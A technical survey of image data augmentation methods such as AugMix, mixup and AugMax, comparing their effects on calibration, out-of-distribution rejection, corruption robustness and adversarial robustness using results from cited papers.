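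Mixup and adversarial training were much worse than standard training on clean images but much better on corrupted ones. Lower confidence alone can produce this pattern, for example when two networks have the same accuracy but one is 15 points less confident on every kind of image.

| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both networks | 95% | 75% |
| Confidence of the first | 98% | 94% |
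| Gap | 3 points too high | 19 points too high |
| Confidence of the second | 83% | 79% |
| Gap | 12 points too low | 4 points too high |

The second network is better calibrated on corrupted images only because its underconfidence offsets the drop in accuracy. Its confidence is no better an indicator of which images are hard.

AugMix seems to reduce calibration error differently from Mixup. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16.5 points, from 71.0% to 87.5%, and cut the calibration error by 14.5 points. The higher accuracy could account for that whole reduction, even if average confidence didn't change. Mixup raised accuracy by only 5.5 points but cut the calibration error by 11.6 points, so much of its improvement probably came from lower confidence.

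On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks trained with AugMix were much better calibrated than those with standard training as the corruptions became more severe. Accuracy falls with severity, so a network can stay calibrated only if its confidence falls too. This result suggests that AugMix does not simply raise confidence everywhere.

In *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification*, May, Caton and Dondio (2026) studied augmentation on medical images, outside the usual benchmarks. They trained two EfficientNet networks on photographs of skin lesions and augmented a randomly chosen part of the training data, but did not test AugMix. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random benign lesion.

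| Augmentation | B0: AUC | B0: ECE | B2: AUC | B2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 5.00% | 0.884 | 2.07% |
| CutMix | 0.894 | 2.63% | 0.882 | 1.79% |
| mixup | 0.879 | 2.54% | 0.870 | 1.98% |
| RandAugment | 0.866 | 2.05% | 0.876 | 1.79% |
| TrivialAugment | 0.880 | 1.79% | 0.884 | 1.68% |

Calibration error fell in all eight cases, but AUC also fell slightly in six. The reductions for the larger network, B2, are at most 0.39 points, and May and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so some of these reductions may be due to chance.

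Benign lesions outnumber melanomas by about 55 to 1 in this data set. A classifier that gave every lesion a melanoma probability of 1.8% would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5, making it useless for diagnosis. The lower calibration errors are valuable only because AUC stayed nearly the same.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose an AugMix network labels a photograph of a dog "cat" with 95% confidence and gives every altered copy the same probabilities. The consistency term would then be zero. If the photograph were a training image, the cross-entropy would still push the network towards "dog", but nothing would correct the mistake on a new image.

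Such mistakes may be common among the errors that remain after training. In the CIFAR-10 flip tests, AugMix made predictions much more stable, yet its error on clean images was nearly as high as with standard training. Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure flips separately for right and wrong predictions, but many wrong ones probably became more stable too. If so, someone who treats agreement among altered copies as a sign of correctness would miss more of the errors.

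Calibration describes groups of predictions, so even good calibration doesn't show which predictions in a group are wrong. Finding mistakes depends on the ranking, meaning whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. In a two-class problem, doubling all logits changes the calibration but not this ranking.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50%. Using confidence as the score, Krumpl and colleagues found an average of 84.75% across their 56 networks, so about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

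### Images of no known class

A classifier trained on ImageNet has to give one of its 1,000 labels to any image, even a handwritten digit or a species not on the list. No label is correct for such an image, so the useful response is to reject it. Augmentation with altered copies of known images provides no examples of images to reject. If it extended the confident part of each decision region, the classifier might even label more unknown images with high confidence.

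Krumpl and colleagues tested how well the network rejects unknown images, using 21 scoring methods and eight sets of unknown images. For each method, they set the threshold so that the network accepted 95% of known images, then measured the share of unknown images it accepted. The last column averages these shares over all methods and image sets.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Unknown images accepted |
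|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.19% | 3.62% | 42.05% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 40.78% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.89% | 2.82% | 41.10% |
| RandAugment | 77.65% | 3.26% | 43.16% |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.18% | 2.19% | 46.45% |
| mixup | 77.55% | 20.40% | 52.89% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 18.79% | 58.89% |

AugMix halved the calibration error but improved rejection of unknown images by only 1.3 points, and the network still accepted about two in five of them. AugMix's AUROC for separating known from unknown images was 89.72%, compared with 84.13% for mixup and 79.65% for CutMix. PixMix improved both accuracy and calibration but made rejection worse.

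The mixup network had a calibration error of 20.40%, while *Co-Mixup* reports 1.2% for mixup on ImageNet. The two networks presumably had different training settings, and Qin and colleagues' results show that mixup's calibration depends strongly on α.

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup made networks less overconfident on unknown images and random noise. This is compatible with mixup's poor rejection, because rejection depends on the difference in scores between known and unknown images. If confidence falls from 98% to 80% on known images and from 80% to 75% on unknown ones, the network is less overconfident on unknown images but worse at telling the two apart. Krumpl and colleagues found such a loss of separation in the largest logits. When the largest logit was used as the score, the original network accepted 30.62% of unknown images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and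 animal photographs. The mixup network accepted 57.70% and the CutMix network 70.93%.

Ranking right answers above wrong ones is a separate ability from rejecting unknown images. Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence separated known from unknown images with an average AUROC of 90.72% when the networks classified the known images correctly, but only 67.70% when they misclassified them. Low confidence did not show whether an image was unfamiliar or difficult. GRAM, a method based on the network's internal features, separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of about 89.7% whether or not the known images were classified correctly, but it did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 50.03%.

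Calibration was also a poor predictor of how well a network rejected unknown images. Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC for unknown images was only −0.17, and most of that correlation came from the adversarially trained networks. Krumpl and colleagues found little or no correlation among the networks trained with data augmentation.

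## Robustness to image corruptions

AugMix made its largest difference on corrupted images. The table gives the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2019, averaged over four network designs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Cutout | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 55.2% |
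| AutoAugment, restricted operations | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| mixup | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

The AugMix paper's introduction gives slightly different averages, but these figures match the paper's results for individual networks. Error on clean CIFAR-10 images barely changed, so the gap between corrupted and clean error shrank from 23.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Error on corrupted images fell for all 15 types of corruption at every severity.

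AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The baseline was rather weak, since Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error. The next table averages the corruption errors within each family of corruptions.

| Family | Standard | AugMix | Smallest and largest reduction |
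|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.3 | 66.0 | Gaussian and shot 14, impulse 15 |
| Blur | 84.0 | 70.5 | Glass 10, motion 18 |
| Weather | 76.8 | 68.0 | Brightness 7, snow 11 |
| Digital | 81.8 | 68.8 | Pixelation 8, contrast 21 |

Robustness improved most on images with contrast changes or motion blur, which AugMix's training images partly resemble. The gains on noisy images are harder to explain because AugMix adds no noise to its training images.

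### Sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns

The Fourier test mentioned earlier offers a partial explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues added 1,024 wave patterns to the CIFAR-10 test images, one at a time. Any 32-by-32 image is a sum of these patterns, each with its own direction and frequency. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up shading and large shapes. The highest-frequency waves alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

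AugMix made the network far less sensitive to medium and high frequencies, but a network trained with Cutout was about as fragile as a standard one.

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all the patterns. Only 81 of the 1,024 patterns have at most four cycles across the image in each direction, so about 92% of the noise energy lies at higher frequencies. A network that is less sensitive to those frequencies should make fewer mistakes on noisy images.

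The test does not show how AugMix reduces this sensitivity. Posterising and solarising can create abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so some AugMix training images may resemble noisy ones.

### Resemblance between training and test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that such resemblances explain much of augmentation's success. In a small experiment, they trained CIFAR-10 networks on blends made with a single type of operation and tested them on motion blur. Operations that move pixels helped considerably, but operations that change colours did not help. Excluding the test corruptions from the training operations, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, is therefore not enough to make the test independent of the training.

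To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues place every image transformation in a feature space. Let h(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer of a Wide ResNet trained with only flips and crops. The position of a transformation t is the average change it causes in these activations,

f(t) = E[h(t(x)) − h(x)],

over 100 training images. Two transformations are close together if they change the activations in similar ways, even if they change the pixels differently.

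The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

min over a of ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖,

where a runs over 100,000 random transformations from the augmentation method, and the expectation is an average over 100 random versions of the corruption. The measure uses the closest augmentation and ignores the rest. A method that only occasionally produces something like motion blur therefore still counts as close to motion blur.

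Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of images with motion blur and images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy, while the distance between the averages of the training and test transformations grew steadily as the share of noisy images fell.

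They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. Adding solarising to a subset brought it much closer to impulse noise, and adding horizontal shifts brought it closer to motion blur. Brightness was an exception, with little correlation. AugMix's blends, without the consistency loss, followed the general trend.

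### Corruptions chosen to be different

If resemblance matters this much, a method that does well on ImageNet-C may do worse on other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new ones, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. For each dataset, they kept the ten furthest from the existing benchmark in their feature space. They set the severities so that an ordinary network had about the same error on the old and new sets, and fixed the selection before testing any augmentation methods.

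The next table shows how much each method reduced the error of an ordinary ResNet-50, in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to random patches of the training images, and Stylized ImageNet gives the images the textures of paintings.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
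| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new, dissimilar corruptions than on ImageNet-C. AugMix's error rose from 49.2% on ImageNet-C to 52.4% on the new corruptions, but it kept about 60% of its advantage over the ordinary network. Patch Gaussian was almost as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C but kept only about an eighth of its own advantage.

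On CIFAR-10, the AugMix network's error rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones. The paper reports this increase as 5.9 points, but the two error rates differ by 4.9. The ordinary network's error was about 27% on both sets, so AugMix reduced error on the new corruptions by roughly 70% as much as on the old ones.

The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their architecture or additional training data, and found no consistent increase in error.

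### Resemblance or general coverage

The alternative explanation is that varied training images cover the region around each original image so well that the network becomes robust to almost any change. Yoo and Yoon's coverage theory formalizes this idea.

AugMix should help only with corruptions that look like something it produces if resemblance matters, but with nearly all corruptions if its coverage is general. The table gives a ResNet-50's error on seven of the ten dissimilar ImageNet corruptions.

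| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 76.3% |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 46.1% |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.8% |

AugMix did not reduce the error on sparkles and slightly increased it on brown noise, which is evidence against a general improvement in robustness to corruptions. Blue noise accounts for nearly half of the gain over the ten corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may be inaccurate for it. With blue noise and the checkerboard excluded, the average error was 54.3% with AugMix and 57.4% with ordinary training.

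Visual resemblance doesn't explain all of these results, however, because AugMix also helped with single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, which look unlike any of its operations. These patterns and blue noise are rich in high frequencies, while brown noise is mostly low-frequency. This fits the Fourier test, in which AugMix improved robustness mainly at medium and high frequencies. The benefit would then extend to corruptions that don't resemble AugMix's operations, but only within a certain range of frequencies.

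Mintun and colleagues think a method that produces many kinds of images is more likely to produce some that resemble a new corruption. They found that adding operations unlike a corruption did little harm as long as a similar one was present, so a broad method can prepare a network for many corruptions at once. They recommend reserving a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, just as researchers reserve images the network has not seen.

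### Stylised synthetic images

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, followed this advice and tested their networks on both sets of corruptions. They replaced part of each training set with new images of each class generated by a diffusion model. They also gave some of the real and synthetic images the colours and textures of paintings, leaving the shapes recognisable, and applied TrivialAugment.

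The table gives the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Random Erasing replaces a random rectangle of each image, much as Cutout does.

| Training method | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | Dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 77.4% | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Random Erasing | 80.3% | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| mixup with CutMix | 82.2% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
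| Stylised synthetic images with TrivialAugment | 82.4% | 71.1% | 61.6% |

AugMix was ten points more accurate than mixup combined with CutMix on the standard benchmark, CIFAR-100-C, but the two were practically equal on the dissimilar set. Results on CIFAR-100-C alone would therefore greatly overstate AugMix's advantage.

Random Erasing shows the reverse pattern, with almost no gain on CIFAR-100-C and a gain of 5.7 points on the dissimilar set. That set includes a checkerboard corruption that hides parts of the image, as Random Erasing does, so some of this gain could also come from the similarity between the augmentation and the corruption.

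TrivialAugment's lead over AugMix on CIFAR-100-C may be partly due to its wider range of operations, including brightness and contrast changes. Siedel and colleagues may also have used AugMix without its consistency loss. Their AugMix network had a 13.4% error on CIFAR-10-C, close to the 13.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues found for blending alone.

Most of the new method's gain on CIFAR-100-C came from restyling and TrivialAugment. On a slightly larger set of corruptions, the two together reached 70.1% accuracy without synthetic images and 71.6% with them. Synthetic images mattered more on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where they raised accuracy on corrupted images from 44.4% to 48.0%.

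With 600 epochs of training, Random Erasing and added noise, the method reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on the dissimilar set. Its 6.5% error on CIFAR-10-C is about half of AugMix's average in 2019, although the network and training length differ. Siedel and colleagues chose their settings partly by measuring robustness on held-out images, so the tuning probably had some exposure to the test corruptions.

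### Robust features inside the network

Two papers from 2026 examine the source of corruption robustness inside the network. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each internal feature changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the image. In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features fell from layer to layer. They then set either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-stage features to zero and retrained only a final linear classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the more stable half.

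Their method applies this idea during the first epochs of training by keeping the most stable filters in the first stage and replacing the others with altered copies of the stable ones, such as flipped copies. The table shows its effect on ResNet-50 networks. The last column is the mCE for corruptions that take the scene's three-dimensional layout into account.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | Dissimilar set mCE | 3D corruptions mCE |
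|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| AugMix with filter selection | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C score by 3.9 points here, compared with 12.2 in the original paper. Part of the difference comes from the stronger baseline here. The AugMix network also had a higher clean error than the original, 23.8% compared with 22.4%, so differences in training probably contributed.

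These results are also some evidence that AugMix's gains don't depend on the standard benchmark. AugMix improved mCE by 4.6 points on the dissimilar set, slightly more than on ImageNet-C. The comparison is approximate because mCE divides by AlexNet's error, which differs between the sets. However, mixup did better than AugMix on all three sets, by the largest margin on the dissimilar one.

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the same group studied how robustness develops during training. They attached a linear classifier to successive layers of a ResNet-50 and compared its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix and mixup narrowed the accuracy gap in the deeper layers but left it nearly unchanged in the early ones. AugMix therefore seems mainly to change how the network uses simple features such as edges and textures,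 with little effect on how stable those features are.

The early layers of an ordinary ResNet-18 responded most similarly to clean and corrupted images near the start of training, then less similarly as training continued. Yang, Shi and colleagues call this robustness fading. They tried to counter it by either freezing the early layers after a few epochs or resetting them to an earlier state partway through training. For an ordinary ResNet-50, freezing raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%.

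The early layers probably do not need to learn robust features before they are frozen. In tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, robustness declined slightly the later the layers were frozen, starting from epoch 0, before any training. Random filters may already be stable enough, and training may make them more sensitive to corruption.

Resetting the early layers of an AugMix network improved its ImageNet-C score from 71.7 to 68.9 (lower is better) but worsened its score on the dissimilar set of corruptions from 74.0 to 75.1. Clean accuracy also fell by two points. The filter selection in *Suppress and Diversify* had the same mixed effect on AugMix. Freezing improved the two scores by only 0.9 and 0.4 points, but did not reduce clean accuracy.

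### Large pretrained models

Many current vision models are pretrained on enormous image collections, so ImageNet-C may no longer test them on unfamiliar corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a collection of captioned web images. High accuracy on ImageNet-C could therefore come from having seen similar images in training, which is Mintun and colleagues' objection on a much larger scale.

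Li and colleagues built a benchmark from six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as replacing an image with a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models on 16 broad classes. Scores on a matching version of ImageNet-C had levelled off among the best models, but scores on the new distortions still varied widely.

Some pretrained models lose little accuracy on corrupted images, which also limits how much augmentation can help. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on ImageNet under nine kinds of change, including compression, blur, noise and fog. CLIP ViT-L/14, which matches images to text, had a clean accuracy of 68.4% and lost 4.5 points on average. A classifier built on DINOv2 ViT-g/14 had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and lost 1.9 points. Augmentation could add no more than these amounts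 on average unless it also improved clean accuracy. The averages include mild changes, so there may be more to gain on severe ones.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to produce similar internal representations for an image and its compressed copy, much as AugMix's consistency loss encourages similar predictions. The representations became more similar, and clean accuracy hardly changed. However, compression had lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by only 3.3 points, so even a perfect correction would have been a modest improvement.

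Siedel and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, on Tiny ImageNet. The gains below come from their full combination of synthetic images, restyling and TrivialAugment.

| Network | Corrupted accuracy without it | Gain | Dissimilar set without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
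| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 24.6% | 23.4 points | 31.0% | 13.7 points |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 54.6% | 7.4 points | 56.0% | 3.4 points |

The pretrained network gained about a third as much as the Wide ResNet on the standard corruptions and a quarter as much on the dissimilar ones. It was still far more accurate, even without the additional augmentation. The two networks differ in architecture and size, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the smaller gain. The simpler combination of TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise added 3.1 and 1.6 points to the pretrained network.

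None of these experiments tests AugMix itself on a model pretrained on web-scale data, but they suggest that general-purpose augmentation would add a few points at most on familiar corruptions, and perhaps more on severe ones.

Training on the expected corruption can help much more, but the benefit is narrow. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 separately on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images. Training on one type of corruption did not affect robustness to the other, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

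Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, trained a copy of a pretrained ViT-B/16 on distorted images to reproduce the features that the original model extracts from clean ones. After further training with labels, the copy correctly classified 84.6% of images with very strong Gaussian noise on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 82.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on the noisy images. The method needs a separate model for each type of distortion, and Alexis and colleagues leave unknown and mixed corruptions to future work.

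Li and colleagues measured how much a large model can gain from training on the same distortions it is tested on. They fine-tuned a ViT-Huge, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions from their benchmark.

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
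| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for models that have not trained on these distortions, and they warn that the fine-tuned model probably relies on cues that people would not use.

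## Robustness to deliberate attack

A corruption does not depend on the network, so a network can classify corrupted images accurately as long as errors around the original images are rare. An attack succeeds if it finds a single error within the allowed size of change. AugMix trains on random changes, so its gains on corrupted images may not extend to changes chosen to cause errors.

### Average case and worst case

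Let L(x + δ, y) be the loss on an image x with label y after a change δ. Training on random copies lowers the average loss, and adversarial training lowers the largest loss within a budget ε:

- random copies: E_δ [L(x + δ, y)]
- adversarial training: max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If one change in a million raises the loss from 0 to 10, the average loss is 0.00001 and the maximum is 10. Training on the average loss barely affects such an error, but an attacker may find it directly by following the gradient.

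A decision region can therefore grow without its nearest boundary moving farther from the image, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. In high dimensions the growth can be enormous. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, and doubling the region's width along 3,071 of them multiplies its volume by more than 10⁹⁰⁰. The distance to the nearest boundary still stays the same if that boundary lies along the remaining dimension.

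Random changes to an image hardly ever point close to the attack direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine above 0.1 with a given direction about once in 70 million tries, and a cosine of 0.1 still means an angle of 84 degrees. A 200-epoch CIFAR training run uses 20 million AugMix blends. If these changed images in random directions, on average fewer than one blend in the whole run would come that close to its image's attack direction. Rotations and colour changes are not random directions, so some blends may come closer, but AugMix does not steer them towards the decision boundary.

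Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, looked at where altered CIFAR-10 images from three classes fall in the feature space of an ordinary network. Images altered with AugMix spread each class over a wider area, but very few came near the borders between classes. Images altered with the PGD attack gathered at the borders and varied little.

### The strength of the attack

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same over that step, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

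In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023) used both attacks on an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. Dense MultiMix, their own method, mixes the internal features of a whole batch of images.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM, budget 8/255 | PGD, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.6% | 88.8% | 99.9% |
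| mixup | 4.0% | 79.1% | 99.7% |
| CutMix | 3.2% | 77.3% | 99.8% |
| AugMix | 3.3% | 58.2% | 98.2% |
| Dense MultiMix | 2.9% | 54.1% | 92.9% |

AugMix cuts the error under FGSM by 30.6 percentage points but the error under PGD by only 1.7, even though PGD had half the budget (4/255 rather than 8/255). The AugMix network's accuracy under PGD is 1.8%. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the network's true accuracy under attack at 8/255 is at most 1.8%. The 41.8% measured with FGSM overstates it by at least 40 points.

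On CIFAR-100, AugMix similarly lowers the error from 87.2% to 79.1% under FGSM and from 99.9% to 96.3% under PGD. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained the AugMix network themselves but took the standard network's results from an earlier paper, so some of the small difference under PGD may come from the training set-up.

Yoo and Yoon used multi-step attacks on three more datasets besides CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack.

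| Dataset | L2, standard | L2, AugMix | L∞, standard | L∞, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 42.1% | 38.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 23.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

AugMix improved robustness to the L2 attack on CIFAR-100, reduced it on Tiny ImageNet and made no difference on ImageNet. The L2 attacks were mild, with a budget of 0.25 on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, where the attack's steps, as on CIFAR-10, could cover only half the budget. The L∞ attack on ImageNet was also mild, with two steps and a budget of 2/255, half the usual one, but it still fooled both networks on 99.7% of the images. Schwinn and colleagues ran stronger attacks on a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which reduced its accuracy to 0%.

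### Clean error and risk under attack

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, tested whether augmentation that lowers error on clean images also lowers error under attack. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of augmentation at a time, raising the share of augmented images from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The three kinds were classical augmentation (flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes), mixup, and new images from generative adversarial networks trained to produce images resembling the training set. They attacked each network with PGD, using L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and either 10 or 100 steps.

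| Augmentation | Clean error | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Lowest, 5.4% at best | Well below mixup |
| mixup | Reduced, but less | Highest in all four attacks |
| Generated images | Almost unchanged | Well below mixup |

Mixup made the networks more accurate on clean images but easier to attack. Generated images did little for clean accuracy, but networks trained on them were among the hardest to attack. Networks trained with classical augmentation did well both on clean images and against 10-step attacks. Under 100-step attacks, error also rose with the share of classically altered images, and the methods differed less because every network was vulnerable.

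The results for mixup conflict with those of Venkataramanan and colleagues, who found that errors were slightly lower with mixup under both attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues point out that the original evidence for mixup's robustness came from FGSM attacks on networks that were also trained with classical augmentation. In their own experiments, mixup was the only augmentation.

They also proposed a measure called prediction-change stress. It is the average, over a set of images, of

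(number of random points at distance ε whose label differs from the image's) / (number of points drawn).

With 1,000 points per image and distances from 0.25 to 2, stress was much lower around the original training images than around test images. Testing on training images would therefore make the decision regions look wider than they are around new images. Around test images, mixup had the highest stress when a large share of images was altered, which matches the ranking of the methods under attack.

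This agreement is surprising, because stress is an average over random directions. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues justify this measure by the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. That is a good reason to sample the surface instead of the whole ball, but random points on the surface still miss the worst one. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away from the image, only about two in 10²⁹ random points at a distance of 0.5 lie beyond it, so the measured stress is zero even though any competent attack succeeds.

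Stress may still rank networks correctly if their boundaries have similar shapes, since the error rate under noise determines the distance to a flat boundary. The evidence for this is weak. It consists of trends across a few kinds of augmentation, with mixup as the main exception. The MNIST network of Ford and colleagues also goes against it, since that network resisted attacks better than an ordinary one but did worse under noise.

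A further experiment estimated how much each training image affected the loss on 200 test images. Altered images had a wider range of effects than originals, both helpful and harmful. In most of the mixup networks, the effects of the mixed images shifted towards harmful when the test images were attacked.

### Noise in a controlled task

Random changes can protect against attacks when there is enough data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels, each showing one curve, and trained a ResNet-34 to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the right answer, so there are no wrong labels and no limit on the number of images.

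Some networks were trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to each pixel. This noise has a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the main attack.

| Image size | Training | L2 attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| 60 × 60 | Ordinary | 0.15 | 12.86% |
| 60 × 60 | With noise | 0.15 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | With noise | 0.15 | 96.50% |
| 120 × 120 | With noise | 0.30 | 88.52% |

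Noise removed about 92% of the errors the network made under attack on the smaller images. The curves the network still got wrong tended to be hard ones, where a slight change of shape would create or remove a crossing.

Kindermans and Staats explain that the generating program could have produced almost none of the attacked images, so the ordinary network never learned how to label them. When they attacked the parameters of the curve instead of the pixels, every result was a genuine curve image, and the most effective attack only reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Adding noise extends the training set to the region around the genuine images, where the attacked images lie.

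The attack's perturbations were also small. By the linear noise formula, a boundary lies more than 0.15 away if the network mislabels fewer than 3% of copies with this noise. For the boundary to lie more than 0.5 away, the usual CIFAR budget, the network would have to mislabel fewer than about two copies in ten billion. Even in the curve task, PGD did far more damage to the noise-trained network than random noise of the same length did.

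The results are also limited by the image size and the training data. In an image with four times as many pixels, an attack vector must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount, and by that standard the larger images were less robust, at 88.52%. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and Kindermans and Staats note that noise worked much less well when others tried it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With only about 33,000 curve images, the network reached just 89.35% without an attack.

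### Choosing the hardest blend

AugMax replaces part of AugMix's randomness with a search. Wang and colleagues draw the operations and chains at random, as in AugMix, but choose the blending weights to raise the loss:

m*, w* = arg max L(x_blend(m, w), y), with m between 0 and 1 and the chain weights w adding up to 1.

The search starts from random weights and takes up to ten gradient steps, or five on ImageNet. The network then learns the correct label for both the original image and the hard blend. A consistency term compares its predictions for the original, the hard blend and an ordinary AugMix blend.

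With three chains, AugMax controls only three independent numbers, the original image's share and two of the chain weights, while someone attacking a CIFAR image controls all 3,072 pixel values. AugMax therefore looks for the worst mixture of the original and the three chain outputs, and these mixtures are a tiny part of the ball that an attacker can search.

Wang and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. Their version keeps separate statistics for clean and hard images and rescales half of the signals separately for each image. The table gives accuracy for a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack tries ten random rotations and shifts and keeps the most harmful.

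| Training method | Clean | Corrupted | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.60% | 71.70% | 30.30% |
| AugMix | 96.25% | 89.08% | 54.30% |
| AugMax | 96.39% | 92.11% | 63.20% |

AugMax improves on AugMix in every column, but both methods rotate and shift images in training, so the spatial attack makes kinds of changes the models have already seen. The paper's main experiments do not test attacks on individual pixel values. On ImageNet the benefit was small. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 34.58% to 35.01%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 68.06% to 67.62%.

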